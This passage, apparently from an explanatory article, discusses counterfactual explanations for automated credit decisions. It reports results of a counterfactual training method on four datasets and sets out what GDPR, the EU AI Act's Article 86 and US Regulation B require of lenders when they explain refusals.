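The lender might instead keep a network and train it so that its counterfactuals look more like real people. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, run a gradient search for counterfactuals during training and pair each finished one with a real example of the wanted class. They then add a penalty to the usual training error:

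penalty = score of the counterfactual − score of the real example

Here the score is the network's score for the wanted class. Reducing the penalty makes unrealistic inputs less likely to get the wanted output. The method also trains the network to resist adversarial changes, using unfinished counterfactuals that differ only slightly from the original inputs.

To protect a feature such as age, the method gives the real example the same age as the counterfactual, so age cannot affect the distance between them. The network should then rely more on features that people can change. Altmeyer and colleagues prove this for linear classifiers under certain assumptions about the data.

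The table compares the results with those of ordinary training on four real datasets. Distance from real examples is the average distance between a counterfactual and real examples of the wanted class. The last two columns are for searches that could not change age.

| Dataset | Distance from real examples | Size of change | Valid answers, ordinary → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | no clear change | no clear change | 99% → 70% |
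| California housing | −11% | −44% | 100% → 100% |
| Credit card default | −10% | **+18%** | 100% → 74% |
| Give Me Some Credit | −11% | **−66%** | 100% → 97% |

On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, people needed much smaller changes, but the network's ordinary accuracy fell substantially. On the credit card dataset, people needed larger changes, and the search failed for about a quarter of them. The average change sizes include only valid answers, so they may be too low if the search fails mostly for people who need large changes.

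Altmeyer and colleagues expect longer searches to find more valid answers. An exact search could show how many of the failed searches involve people who have no way to get the wanted output. Until someone tests this, a lender should treat counterfactual training as an experiment to run on its own data. Counterfactual training also doesn't make the network easier for a loan officer to follow.

### What the law asks for

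The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in the EU a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough.

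The judgment allows a counterfactual but does not require one. The Court said it could be enough to tell the person how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. A range such as "approval at any income from 45,000 to 67,500 if nothing else changes" fits that description even better than a single changed input. The explanation must cover the procedure actually applied, so a lender takes a risk if it relies on an approximate tree that sometimes gives different results from its real model.

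Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Anyone significantly and adversely affected by such a decision can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article does not mention counterfactuals, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

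Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules on high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for credit scoring. The proposal would keep the date of Article 86 but postpone the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. A lender should check the current text of the Act to see whether the right is in force for its model.

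In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles applicants to the specific principal reasons for a refusal but does not mention counterfactuals. Under the official interpretation, a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant, so a notice can give "length of residence" as a reason without stating how long would have been enough. A lender may add a counterfactual, but it must still give the reasons.

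The main reason for a refusal can involve a different feature from the smallest change that would reverse it. The official interpretation allows lenders to find the reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, among other methods. Suppose those people earn 46,000, owe 18,000 and have 0.9 past defaults on average. Under the lender's linear model, our applicant is 0.6 points behind them on income, 0.3 on debt and 0.2 on defaults, so the main reason for her refusal is her income. But to pass, she would need to either earn 10,000 more or pay off about 6,700 of debt, so the smaller change is to her debt.

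Artelt and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of computing explanations could affect which future laws are feasible. That difficulty does not prevent compliance with these three rules, because none of them requires the smallest change. A lender that tells applicants "this is the least you need to do" goes beyond the rules, and it needs a model and a search method that can guarantee the change is the smallest.
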